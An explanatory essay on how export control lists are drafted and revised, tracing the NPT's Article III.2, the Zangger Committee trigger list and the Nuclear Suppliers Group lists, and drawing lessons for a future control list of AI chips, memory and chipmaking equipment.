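# Writing and updating a control list: from the nuclear trigger lists to AI chips and chipmaking equipment

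## The treaty phrase and the items an AI list would name

A control list names the goods that a seller may export only on certain conditions or not at all. Governments need such lists because treaties and statutes usually describe dangerous goods in words too general for an official deciding whether to let a particular crate through. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), whose text the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs publishes, dates from 1968 and has been in force since 1970. In it, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any, and all parties keep the right to use nuclear energy for civilian ends. One sentence of the treaty restricts trade in nuclear equipment without listing the equipment, and supplier states have been writing and revising the list since the early 1970s. People who draft international agreements on AI now need a similar list for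 chips and the machines that make them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, published a draft agreement in November 2025.

### The sentence, part by part

Under Article III, paragraph 2 of the treaty, each party "undertakes not to provide" certain goods to "any non-nuclear-weapon State for peaceful purposes" unless the nuclear material concerned is under safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

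Item (a) on the paragraph's short list is "source or special fissionable material". The NPT does not define these terms, but the IAEA's 1956 Statute defines both. Source material is uranium as it occurs in nature, uranium depleted in the isotope 235, and thorium. A fuel or weapons programme starts from these materials. Special fissionable material is plutonium-239, uranium-233, and uranium in which the share of the isotopes 235 and 233 is higher than in nature. Because the definitions depend on isotopes, a laboratory can determine whether a sample qualifies. The Statute also lets the IAEA's Board of Governors add materials without a new treaty.

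Item (b) covers equipment and materials "especially designed or prepared" for making, processing or using special fissionable material. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state (one that made and exploded a device before 1 January 1967), but it gives no definition or measurable test for "especially designed or prepared". The Zangger Committee, an informal group of supplier states that took up the question in 1971, calls itself the "faithful interpreter" of the paragraph. Its members note the missing definition in a working paper of March 2026, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The phrase is easy to apply to a gas centrifuge for enriching uranium but harder to apply to a valve, because much the same valve might go into an enrichment plant or a chemical works. An official can't settle the question by measuring the valve, and has to find out what the maker designed it for or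 what somebody later did to prepare it.

Article III.2 specifies exports "for peaceful purposes" because Article I already forbids nuclear-weapon states to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make a bomb. Article III.2 governs the ordinary sale of reactors, fuel and plant. It binds every party as a seller but does not cover sales to nuclear-weapon states. Non-nuclear-weapon states that have joined the NPT have already agreed, under Article III.1, to safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. The Zangger Committee's members therefore consider Article III.2 most important for exports to states outside the treaty, which may have accepted no other non-proliferation obligation.

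The word "unless" means that a supplier may deliver a centrifuge or a reactor once the paragraph's condition is met. Article III.3 likewise requires safeguards to avoid hampering the parties' economic or technological development, and Article IV protects an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy.

The condition applies to the nuclear material and does not require inspection of the equipment itself. The supplier of a reactor has to make sure that the fuel going in and the plutonium coming out are under safeguards. The treaty covers equipment because of the material that will pass through it. AI chips have no obvious counterpart to that material. They perform computation, which leaves no material to weigh afterwards, so an AI agreement will probably have to require inspection of the chips themselves.

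Safeguards are technical measures the IAEA uses to check independently that states are not misusing nuclear facilities or diverting material from peaceful uses. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the IAEA document on the safeguards duties of NPT parties, which sets the goal of "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. States account for the material they hold, and inspectors check those accounts. The U.S. Department of Energy (2021) lists the measures as on-site inspections, physical measurements, checks on facility design, surveillance, environmental sampling, and seals that show tampering. For 2025, the IAEA reported nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, nearly 1,400 cameras in place, and more than 24,000 seals checked, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation,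 resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Safeguards are meant to make it likely that others discover a diversion early enough to act, and thereby to deter it, but they cannot physically stop a government that has decided to divert material.

### How an AI chip is made

The goods on an AI list would come from an industry that works in stages, often with different firms and countries at each. Nearly every stage produces a separate item that the list could name.

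An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to quickly multiply large tables of numbers (matrices), which is most of the computation in training or running a large AI model. Making one starts with design. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks the flagship chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD in the United States and of Huawei and Cambricon in China. For Google's chips, Broadcom, another US chip designer, handles the physical design and places the manufacturing orders.

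Nvidia ships far more AI computing capacity than any other company. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of shipments in the last quarter of 2025, credits it with 2.96 million H100-equivalents, about 65.5 percent of the total. Google had 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the capacity of all the accelerators sold in recent years at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The roughly 4.5 million shipped in one quarter is large compared with that figure. Most of the world's AI computing capacity is only a few years old, and a list that described the chips of 2023 well would already cover a shrinking share of it.

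A finished chip design goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, a foundry company in Taiwan, controls about 90 percent of the world's advanced fabrication. A lithography tool uses light to print the circuit pattern on a silicon wafer. Other machines lay down thin films, etch material away and measure the result, and the cycle repeats for each layer. The factory then cuts the wafer into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. In the *Summary* of its draft, MIRI treats this chain as the means by which governments could control AI: Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC makes them on machines that come only from ASML.

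ASML sells few machines. ASML (2026) reported selling 300 new and 27 used lithography systems of all types in 2025, down from 380 and 38 the year before, although its revenue rose from €28.3 billion to €32.7 billion. In the first quarter of 2026 it sold 67 new and 12 refurbished systems, and heise online's *Lithography systems* attributes two-thirds of the revenue to EUV machines. In the third quarter it sold 17 EUV machines, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Rekordot döntött az ASML 2026 harmadik negyedévében* (2026). ASML expects its planned capacity to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*. Shilov (2026), in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, describes customers eager to secure orders for 2030.

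Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped about seven million Hopper and Blackwell chips, excluding those sold to China. An entry for accelerators would therefore cover millions of chips, while an entry for EUV machines would cover some dozens of new machines a year, all from one seller, and an inspectorate could plausibly keep a file on each of them.

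A logic die also needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking memory chips and placing the stacks right beside the die. Three firms make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. All three were effectively sold out in May 2026, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reported that the shortage should last through 2027. Each generation of accelerator carries more HBM. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes, the later H200 has 141, and the B300, which went on sale in mid-2025, has 288. Memory is the most expensive part of the chip. Epoch AI estimates that its share of component spending for the leading US accelerators rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025.

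HBM is exported on its own as well as inside accelerators. Samsung shipped an estimated seven million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new US export controls restricted the trade. A list covering only finished accelerators would have missed those shipments. An entry for lithography tools affects memory indirectly, because memory makers need the tools too. According to heise online, memory makers accounted for most of ASML's revenue in early 2026.

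Packaging joins the logic die to the HBM stacks. TSMC sets them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections. It calls this process CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The accelerator does not exist as a single object until this step, which comes late in production. Epoch AI estimates that the logic die is made roughly 16 weeks before shipment and packaged roughly eight weeks before. A rule that named only the finished accelerator would therefore leave out, on any given day, about two months' worth of dies not yet joined to their memory.

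The last step is assembly into servers, which Nvidia does for some and firms such as Dell and Supermicro do for others. A typical server of the H100 generation holds eight accelerators, while most chips of the Blackwell generation go into racks of 72. Chips therefore often cross borders inside a server or part of a rack, and an entry written for "chips" has to be worded so that it covers them in that form too.

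The stages differ in how much of their output goes to AI, and therefore in how much a restriction would affect other users. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12 percent of the advanced logic dies. The remaining dies went largely into phones, personal computers and networking gear. A restriction on HBM would thus fall almost entirely on AI, while a restriction on advanced logic chips in general would fall mostly on users outside AI. Epoch AI expects AI's share of advanced logic to grow as Nvidia's next chips move to a newer manufacturing process.

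### The annexes nobody has written

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement from MIRI that would halt progress toward AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Because the agreement works largely through hardware, it has to define that hardware. It defines "AI chips" as "specialized integrated circuits designed primarily for AI computations", plus other hardware that owners can effectively repurpose for that use. "AI chip manufacturing equipment" covers equipment used to fabricate, test, assemble or package these chips, such as equipment for lithography, deposition, etching, measurement and advanced packaging. Bracketed notes after the two definitions call for a more precise definition of the chips and a more complete list of the equipment, both in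 annexes that do not exist.

"Designed primarily for" resembles "especially designed or prepared" and raises the same problem. Scher and colleagues concede that no "bright line" separates AI chips from other advanced chips. Their draft would therefore require monitoring of any set of chips that could train or run AI and that exceeds 16 H100-equivalents in total, whatever the maker intended. This threshold is sensible for a data centre but helps less at a border, where a shipment may hold a single accelerator and where the draft would also have an international body track and approve chip sales. The threshold can't be applied to lithography machines, because they have no capacity in H100-equivalents.

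Scher and colleagues defend the omission by pointing to the NPT, which left the details of inspections to later agreements between each state and the IAEA. Item (b) of Article III.2 is a closer parallel, because there too the negotiators agreed on the name of a class of goods and left others to work out what belonged in it.

As of December 2026, no AI treaty with such a list is in force. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Chip exporters today have to obey national lists, above all that of the United States.

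## How the Zangger Committee turned the phrase into a list

About a year after the treaty came into force, fifteen supplier states began meeting in Vienna to work out what Article III.2 required of them. Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, chaired the meetings, and the group took his name. Some of the fifteen had already joined the treaty and the others expected to. Evans (2014) points out in *Revising export control lists* that governments at the time interpreted the treaty's undefined terms differently.

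According to the Zangger Committee's *History*, the members wanted an agreed meaning for "especially designed or prepared" and export procedures that would work "on a basis of fair commercial competition". The commercial aim helps explain the list. A buyer who accepts safeguards has to admit inspectors and keep accounts for them, and would usually rather not. If one supplier demanded safeguards with a reactor vessel and its competitor did not, a buyer outside the treaty would order from the competitor. A shared list let all the suppliers adopt the same reading at once, so that none would lose sales by being stricter than the others.

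### What went on the list and what stayed off

British Foreign Office files, now online with short summaries, give some idea of the bargaining. One summary, *Pages 13-17 from FCO 551200* (2023), lists the delegations at a Vienna meeting: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The summary gives the date as February 1975, but the meeting was almost certainly in 1973, because the file is from that year and the delegates were still waiting for an official Soviet reaction.

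Britain wanted the list as short as possible, according to *Pages 22-28 from FCO 96991* (2023). Members favoured items that officials could easily identify and that reactors could not run without. Complete reactors and several of their components qualified. Spent-fuel shipping casks and primary coolant pumps did not, although pumps for liquid metal did reach the published list. I.T. Manley, head of the Atomic Energy Division of Britain's Department of Energy, reviewed the papers in 1979. Manley's letter, in *Pages 20-21 from FCO 96991* (2023), describes broad agreement, with only a few items discussed and just two excluded.

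Zirconium was one of the harder cases. *Pages 53-55 from FCO 551200* (2023) records that Britain opposed listing it because officials would struggle to tell nuclear from other civil uses. The metal went on the list anyway, but the entry covered only tubes that were especially designed or prepared for a reactor, in quantities above 500 kilograms, and with less than one part of hafnium to 500 parts of zirconium. Hafnium absorbs neutrons, so reactor builders need zirconium that is nearly free of it, while most chemical plants do not. The hafnium limit therefore gave officials a measurable way to help distinguish nuclear from other uses.

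These papers come from one government and probably make Britain's part in the result look larger than it was. The Soviet Union was a major supplier but did not sit on the Committee. In late February 1973, American officials tried to win its support for the draft. They presented the list as a compromise, and the Soviet side asked for a few more items, according to *Pages 11-12 from FCO 551200* (2023). The Soviet Union had its own list, wanted explanations of several of the Committee's entries, and did not plan to attend the Committee's March meeting, according to *Pages 4-9 from FCO 551200* (2023). By the following summer it was ready to adopt the common text.

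### Two memoranda and a bundle of letters

The members had reached consensus in 1972 on "understandings" set out in two memoranda. Memorandum A deals with nuclear material. It takes its definitions from the IAEA's Statute and lets a government disregard exports to one country over twelve months if they are below these amounts: 50 effective grams of special fissionable material (a measure that weights uranium by its enrichment), 500 kilograms of natural uranium, and 1,000 kilograms of depleted uranium or thorium. It also exempts uranium or thorium if the government is satisfied that it will be used only in non-nuclear products such as alloys and ceramics.

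Memorandum B lists equipment and non-nuclear materials such as graphite, and an annex "clarifies" each item. Both memoranda set the same conditions for a sale to a non-nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty. The supplier must tell the buyer that the nuclear material involved may not go into explosives, and must satisfy itself that IAEA safeguards will apply to that material. It must also obtain assurances that the buyer will not re-export the goods to another such state unless that state accepts safeguards too.

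Governments then adopted the memoranda by exchanging notes with one another, each declaring that it would carry out the understandings through its own export laws. Most also sent identical letters to the Director General of the IAEA, asking the agency to circulate enclosed, edited versions of the memoranda. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974) reproduces the letters of 22 August 1974. Eight governments sent the standard letter: Australia, Canada, Denmark, Finland, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. West Germany and the Netherlands, which had not yet ratified the NPT, sent a version without the reference to a commitment under Article III.2. The agency published the whole set on 3 September as an information circular, INFCIRC/209, and the list has kept that number since.

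The commitment in the standard letter is one sentence, in which the government states that it "has decided to act in this context in accordance with the attached memoranda", without promising anything to anyone. In a history of their first two decades, which the IAEA circulated with its *Communications Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1990), the members state that the understandings "have no status in international law" and are arrangements that each state enters into unilaterally.

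The list nevertheless has legal effect through national law. The treaty binds each party not to supply "especially designed or prepared" equipment without safeguards. The list is the members' announced reading of those words, and each member writes that reading into its export law. A company that ships a listed pressure vessel without a licence therefore breaks its own country's law and can be prosecuted there. A government that departs from the list does not break an international rule merely by doing so. Other states could still accuse it of violating Article III.2, but they would have to argue from the treaty's words, using the list as evidence of how suppliers generally interpret them. A treaty party outside the Committee is in much the same position, because it is bound by the treaty's wording but not by the list.

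To allow some mutual checking, the members exchange confidential returns each April showing what they have exported, or licensed for export, to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the NPT. A member that suspects a competitor of undercutting it can look at that competitor's returns.

They have also received endorsements from the conferences at which NPT parties review the treaty every five years or so. In 1975 the conference noted the suppliers' common requirements without naming the Committee. In 1985, according to the Zangger Committee (2026), the parties in effect approved its main activity by asking that further improvements to the list take account of advances in technology. Fritz Schmidt, who chaired the Committee from 1993 to 2005, argued in *Closing the Gaps* (Schmidt, 2005) that it should be unacceptable for parties to look only to the letter of the treaty and ignore what they had jointly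 declared over the years. His argument concerns how parties ought to behave and does not change the list's legal status.

Because the arrangement was informal, no parliament had to ratify the list, and the members could change it by the same exchange of notes and letters. But the tie to the treaty kept out France, a large exporter that had refused to sign the NPT. In March 1974, before the letters went out, the National Security Council Under Secretaries' Committee's *Action Plan for Implementing NSDM 235* (1974) proposed talks with other suppliers, since the Zangger Committee had neither the membership nor the scope to manage sensitive exports. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), which draws on British archives, reports that the Zangger Committee's list was described at the time as the lowest common denominator. Charles Van Doren, a US official, told the British that it might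 have been wiser to word the conclusions more broadly, without tying them to the NPT. The remedy was the Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in 1975 with France as a member.

Van Doren's regret seems only partly justified. Without the treaty phrase, the Committee would have had no shared obligation to interpret, and the Soviet Union and the Western suppliers probably would not have accepted the same text so quickly. Drafters of an AI agreement seem to face a similar choice. Attaching the list to the treaty would give it a legal basis but lose the exporters that refuse to join.

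### The reactor entry

The entry for nuclear reactors shows most of the Committee's drafting methods. In the IAEA circular of 1974, it first defines a reactor by its function, as something that can keep a controlled chain reaction going. It then excludes "zero energy" reactors, meaning those designed to make no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year. To close an obvious loophole, the drafters added a note saying that the exclusion does not cover a reactor that somebody could reasonably modify to make significantly more.

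Reactors are shipped in pieces, so the annex also defines what counts as part of a reactor. The definition covers the items within the reactor vessel or attached directly to it, the equipment that controls the power level in the core, and the components that normally contain, touch or control the primary coolant, the fluid that carries heat out of the core. A company that ships the whole set of major items covered by this definition has exported a reactor, even if it sends them in separate consignments. With a similar definition, an AI control list could treat a rack of accelerators as one item even if its trays were shipped separately.

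The drafters listed the specific parts that would be covered when sold singly. In 1974 there were six: pressure vessels, machines for loading and unloading fuel, control rods, pressure tubes, zirconium tubes, and pumps for liquid-metal coolant. The current list, in the IAEA's *Communication dated 13 November 2025 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2025), has ten. An unlisted part within the boundary is exempt from the procedures when sold singly, unless the exporting government decides otherwise. Every government reserved the right to do so, and the United States used that right on the first day, pointing out in a separate letter of 22 August 1974 that its existing rules already required safeguards on more items than the list contained.

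The drafters deliberately left out some parts because of how they were sold. The 1974 annex describes reactor internals, such as support columns, core plates and thermal shields, as "unique, especially designed and prepared, critical, large and expensive", so they met the treaty's test. But the company that supplied the reactor normally supplied the internals too, since it had to guarantee the reactor's safety, and the drafters considered separate sales unlikely. The passage was still there in 1990, but the members have since given internals their own entry. Leaving out a part because of a commercial practice is safe only while that practice continues, which might not be long in the AI chip business, where firms constantly change who assembles and packages what.

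Between the 1974 and 2025 texts, numerical limits also moved from the entries into the explanatory notes. The original entry for pressure tubes applied only above 50 atmospheres. The current one covers any tube especially designed or prepared to hold both fuel and primary coolant in a reactor, and a note adds that such tubes work at elevated pressure, "sometimes in excess of 5 MPa" (about 50 atmospheres). The current text likewise gives the hafnium ratio for zirconium as only "typically" true of reactor-grade tubes. Under the original pressure-tube entry, a manufacturer could avoid the control by rating a tube for 49 atmospheres. The change closes that loophole, but the number is now only a clue to what the tube is for, so officials have lost a test they could apply without asking about anyone's purpose.

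For coolant pumps, the drafters chose an intermediate test. The current entry covers pumps especially designed or prepared to circulate primary coolant, and its note includes any pump certified to a named section of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code or an equivalent standard. An official who knows nothing about pumps can ask for the certificate. The test is clever because manufacturers need the certificate to sell pumps to reactor builders, so they have little incentive to avoid certification.

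### Thirty tonnes of graphite, then one kilogram

Graphite slows neutrons, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium, but it is also an ordinary industrial material. It therefore needed a different sort of entry, one that begins with properties a laboratory can measure. The graphite must have a density above 1.50 grams per cubic centimetre and a purity better than 5 parts per million "boron equivalent".

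Boron is the yardstick because it absorbs neutrons very strongly, and graphite with much boron in it is useless in a reactor. Other impurities absorb neutrons too, to differing degrees, so the current annex includes a formula for converting each of them into the amount of boron that would do the same harm. For an impurity Z, the conversion factor is

CF = (σ_Z × A_B) / (σ_B × A_Z)

where σ is the element's tendency to capture slow neutrons (its thermal capture cross section) and A is its atomic mass. The laboratory multiplies CF by the concentration of Z in parts per million, does the same for every impurity including boron, and adds up the results. Carbon does not count as an impurity. Suppose an element captures neutrons a tenth as readily as boron and its atoms weigh twice as much. Its CF is 0.1 × ½ = 0.05, so 20 parts per million of it count as 1 part per million of boron.

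In 1974 the graphite entry applied only to quantities above 30 tonnes for any one recipient country in any twelve months. It had no condition about use, but the quantity served as a substitute, since a graphite reactor needs tens or hundreds of tonnes and most other customers for material this pure need less. A patient buyer could still avoid the control by taking 29 tonnes a year and, on a literal reading, could take another 29 from a second supplier, because each government's memorandum covered only its own exports.

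The 30-tonne threshold was still in force in the consolidated list of 1990. By the time of the IAEA's *Communication of 24 January 2017 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2017), it had fallen to 1 kilogram, and the members had dropped the reference to a country and a year. These changes alone would have brought almost every sale of pure graphite under control, so the members also limited the entry to graphite "for use in a nuclear reactor", with a note leaving the exporting government to determine whether that was the use. In 2020 they stated explicitly that graphite for other uses is not controlled. Since 2025 the same note has headed the whole section on non-nuclear materials, so it also applies to heavy water.

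| List | Graphite floor | Condition about use |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 30 tonnes per country in 12 months | None |
| 1990 | 30 tonnes per country in 12 months | None |
| 2017 | 1 kilogram | For use in a reactor; the government decides |
| 2025 | 1 kilogram | As in 2017, with other uses expressly free |

The density and purity figures did not change in half a century, but the effect of the minimum quantity did. It once separated reactor builders from everybody else, and now it does little more than exempt samples. The end-use condition now makes that distinction, and its reliability is limited by what the government knows about the buyer.

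### Fifty years of revisions

The members call their changes "clarifications", on the theory that the treaty phrase always meant what the new text spells out. The table follows the dated summary in the Zangger Committee's 2026 working paper.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Added heavy water plants (agreed in November 1977) and a few items of enrichment equipment |
| February 1984 | Set out gas centrifuge equipment in detail |
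| August 1985 | Added reprocessing equipment |
| February 1990 | Itemised equipment for gaseous diffusion |
| May 1992 | Added specific equipment for heavy water production |
| April 1994 | Added equipment for several other enrichment methods; changed the entry for coolant pumps |
| May 1996 | Updated the sections on reactors, non-nuclear materials, fuel fabrication and heavy water |
| March 2000 | Added uranium and plutonium conversion plants (Revision 2) |
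| February 2008 | Expanded the text on isotope separation; added valves for centrifuge plants |
| July 2009 | Corrected minor errors |
| June 2014 | Issued an updated list with the 2008 and 2009 changes in the main text (Revision 3) |
| February 2017 | Clarified neutron detectors, deuterium and heavy water (Revision 4) |
| February 2020 | Freed graphite not meant for reactors; widened the text on fuel-breaching machines and dissolvers (Revision 5) |
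| November 2025 | Updated heavy water production; freed heavy water not meant for reactors (Revision 6) |

New technology accounts for some of this. In 1974 the list covered uranium enrichment in one line, for equipment "especially designed or prepared for the separation of isotopes of uranium", and one sentence of explanation. Gas centrifuges improved greatly over the next ten years, and in 1984 the members responded by adding far more detail. The consolidated text in the IAEA's 1990 circular defines a rotor tube as a thin-walled cylinder between 75 and 400 millimetres across, with walls no thicker than 12 millimetres, made from one of several very strong materials, such as maraging steel above a stated tensile strength. Some of the parts that do not rotate are easy to make and use ordinary materials. For those, the drafters noted that a plant needs so many that the size of an order can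 itself indicate what the buyer is building.

Technology can't account for all of it. The United States had enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion since 1945, yet the members itemised the equipment only in 1990. In that list, "jet nozzle" and "vortex" separation units had headings but no entries, and the detail for aerodynamic methods came in 1994. The members didn't add conversion plants, which among other things turn uranium into the gas that enrichment plants use, until 2000. *Page 32 from FCO 96_1386* (2023) records that long before then, Zangger told British officials at a meeting in Berne that the lists were out of date and ought to cover conversion. When the members added the conversion section, they moved two existing entries on plutonium into it from the reprocessing section, according to the letter in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2010*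 (2010).

The reprocessing section changed in method as well as length. In 1974 the drafters wrote that "in the present state of technology only two items" met the treaty's test: machines for chopping up spent fuel and tanks for dissolving it. The 1985 revision had six entries, introduced with the word "include". This meant that an unlisted item might now be covered, whereas before it was outside the section, at least until a government invoked its reserved right. Companies would no doubt prefer a closed list, but a closed list becomes incomplete as soon as someone invents another machine that meets the test.

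Paperwork slowed the revisions too. For Revision 2, thirty-two governments sent the IAEA letters dated 15 November 1999, China and Russia followed later, and the new list came out in March 2000. In 2007 the members streamlined their internal decisions and the way they notify the agency, but they still needed consensus. For Revision 6 the chair, Louise Fluger Callesen of Denmark, sent a single letter on behalf of all 39 governments on 13 November 2025, and the IAEA circulated it eight days later.

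### The objection to heavy water plants

The 1977 revision caused the one recorded legal dispute about what the Committee may list. The members wanted to align their list with the one the Nuclear Suppliers Group had just agreed, which included plants that produce heavy water. Belgium, Italy and Switzerland objected, arguing that such plants fell outside the legal scope of Article III.2(b) and that listing them would therefore implicitly modify the treaty.

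The history of 1990 gives only this conclusion, but the reasoning is not hard to reconstruct. Heavy water is water in which deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, replaces ordinary hydrogen. Like graphite, it lets a reactor run on natural uranium, and the reactor produces plutonium. Heavy water can therefore count as material for the production of special fissionable material, and it had been on the list since 1974. A heavy water plant is one step further removed, because no uranium or plutonium passes through it. It makes a material that is used in the reactor that makes plutonium. If the phrase covers the plant, it is hard to see why it would not also cover the factory that makes the plant's distillation columns.

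The objection seems strong as a reading of the text, but leaving the plants uncontrolled would have been poor non-proliferation policy. A country with its own heavy water plant can run reactors without importing heavy water, so suppliers lose that source of leverage over it. The members avoided choosing between the text and the policy because the three governments let the entry go forward and announced that they would control the plants under their commitments to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, which did not claim to interpret the NPT. Exporters in Italy therefore faced the same restriction as exporters in Britain, for a different official reason.

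Nobody seems to have settled the legal point. The three governments did not send letters for the consolidated list in 1990, but they did for Revision 2 in 1999. They are also among the 39 governments behind Revision 6, which extends the heavy water section further.

The Committee's list leaves out dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, because, as Evans explains, the Committee can list only items especially designed or prepared for nuclear purposes. *Pages 216-222 from FCO 177-101* (2023) records a British official's reply when France suggested a longer trigger list. The official said that the Committee's mandate was to determine what is "especially designed or prepared", and was unsure whether the French items were dual-use goods.

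An AI agreement could face the same argument. The MIRI draft names equipment for making AI chips, so a lithography tool that prints accelerators is clearly covered. A machine that makes only high-bandwidth memory is one step further back in production, because it makes a component that another factory joins to the chip. A government that wants to protect its memory-equipment makers could argue what Belgium, Italy and Switzerland argued. Drafters can prevent this by naming the earlier production steps in the treaty itself.

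The old section described two ways of making heavy water, one that exchanges hydrogen isotopes between water and hydrogen sulphide and another that does so between ammonia and hydrogen. In Revision 6, the members added three more: combined electrolysis and catalytic exchange, combined industrial reforming and catalytic exchange, and bithermal hydrogen-water exchange. To cover the equipment for these, they wrote a new entry for columns packed with the catalyst and updated the entry for systems that upgrade heavy water.

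They also deleted the entry for infrared absorption analysers. Heavy water plants use these instruments, but according to the letter in the IAEA circular, the ones they use are not especially designed or prepared for making heavy water. A country secretly building a heavy water plant would want these general-purpose instruments as much as it did before November 2025, but the wording of Article III.2 gives the Committee no ground for listing them.

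## Choosing the test: what an item is designed for or what it can do

A list that covers only items designed for a controlled use will let through general-purpose goods such as the infrared analysers. Drafters can also list an item by its measurable performance, list it by name, or make the control depend on the buyer's intended use. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) uses all four tests today. It at first relied mainly on design, and added most of the others after Iraq showed how much a buyer could do with unlisted goods.

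### India's test and the London guidelines

According to *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Strulak, 1993), suppliers had asked for safeguards and assurances of peaceful use since the 1950s. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India, which had not joined the NPT, described the explosion as peaceful too. The test demonstrated that a buyer could misuse technology supplied for peaceful ends, according to the NSG's own history in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

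In 1975 Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany met several times in London, and more governments took part from 1976 to 1978. They started from the Zangger Committee's work and agreed on guidelines with their own trigger list, which the IAEA published in 1978 as INFCIRC/254.

The guidelines respond to India's nuclear explosion mainly by setting conditions on sales. In the version in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Brazil* (2007), the buyer's government must formally exclude any use that would result in "any nuclear explosive device", which rules out peaceful explosions too. Under the guidelines, suppliers should also show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. The trigger list kept the treaty's test of whether an item is "especially designed or prepared".

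The NSG's guidelines stayed in place, but by its own account the group was not active between 1978 and 1991. France's position and changing American priorities seem to explain much of this inactivity. The Zangger Committee kept revising its list in those years, so the NSG's 1978 list fell well behind.

### What Iraq bought

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards on the material it declared, but its purchases revealed a gap in export controls. In the case of a centrifuge, the trigger list covers the spinning rotor tube but not the machines that shape metal tubes, because factories use such machines for many other products. A country that could not buy rotors could buy the machine and the steel and make its own. The NSG's history, in the IAEA's 2026 circular, describes without naming Iraq how a party to the NPT with a secret weapons programme acquired dual-use items that the guidelines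 did not cover and used them to build trigger list items.

The Wisconsin Project, a research group affiliated with the University of Wisconsin's law school, examined the US Commerce Department's documents on exports to Iraq from 1985 through 1990. It counted 771 licences for dual-use goods worth $1.5 billion. Only about $500 million worth arrived, because some contracts fell through and sanctions stopped other deliveries after Iraq invaded Kuwait.

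A gap in the list does not fully explain these sales. The American exporters had applied for licences, so American rules already covered the goods, and officials approved the sales anyway. According to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1994), a report from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the United States approved more than 1,500 licences to export dual-use items, mainly high-speed computers, to eight countries with suspected nuclear weapons programmes. Officials approved some of the sensitive applications without consulting the Energy Department. A common international list could keep a buyer from turning to a supplier with no controls, but officials could still approve the licence.

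### The second list

The NSG met in Warsaw in April 1992 and agreed on guidelines for dual-use exports and a list of the items they covered. In July, Douglas Hogg, a British Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that 27 countries had taken part and meant to apply the new rules by the end of the year (Hansard, 1992). VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* puts the number of dual-use items at about 65. The 1978 guidelines became Part 1 of INFCIRC/254 and the dual-use guidelines became Part 2. The members also updated the trigger list to match the Zangger Committee's more detailed one, and agreed to sell trigger list items to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if all its nuclear activities were under safeguards.

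Part 2 covers work on the weapon as well as the fuel cycle. In 1990 a committee of the NPT review conference had asked states to coordinate their controls on items such as tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the yield of some weapons. Article III.2 doesn't mention tritium, so the Zangger Committee could not have listed it.

The NSG calls its trigger list "illustrative" and its dual-use list "definitive". The trigger list gives examples of items that meet a rule, "especially designed or prepared". If somebody invents a new centrifuge part that meets this rule, an official can control it before anybody has written an entry for it. The dual-use list has no such rule. Nearly any good machine could help a weapons programme somehow, so if the list were open-ended, toolmakers wouldn't know which of their machines were controlled. A machine that falls outside the wording of an entry in the dual-use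 list (Part 2) is not controlled by that entry, although a separate catch-all rule may still apply.

The NSG limits the dual-use list to items that are "significant" and "controllable". An item is presumably significant if it could make what the guidelines call a "major contribution" to a nuclear explosive or an unsafeguarded fuel cycle. Bolts would fail that test, even though a plant needs them. An item is presumably controllable if officials can recognise it and if most of the world's supply comes from suppliers who apply the guidelines.

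Computers may have failed the second condition. Most of the licences that worried GAO were for computers, yet the dual-use list in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019) has no entry for them. By 2019 an ordinary office computer outperformed the high-speed machines of the 1980s, and no group of governments could have kept such computers from a determined buyer. AI chips are far harder to make and come from far fewer firms, but anyone drafting a list of them should consider how long that will remain true.

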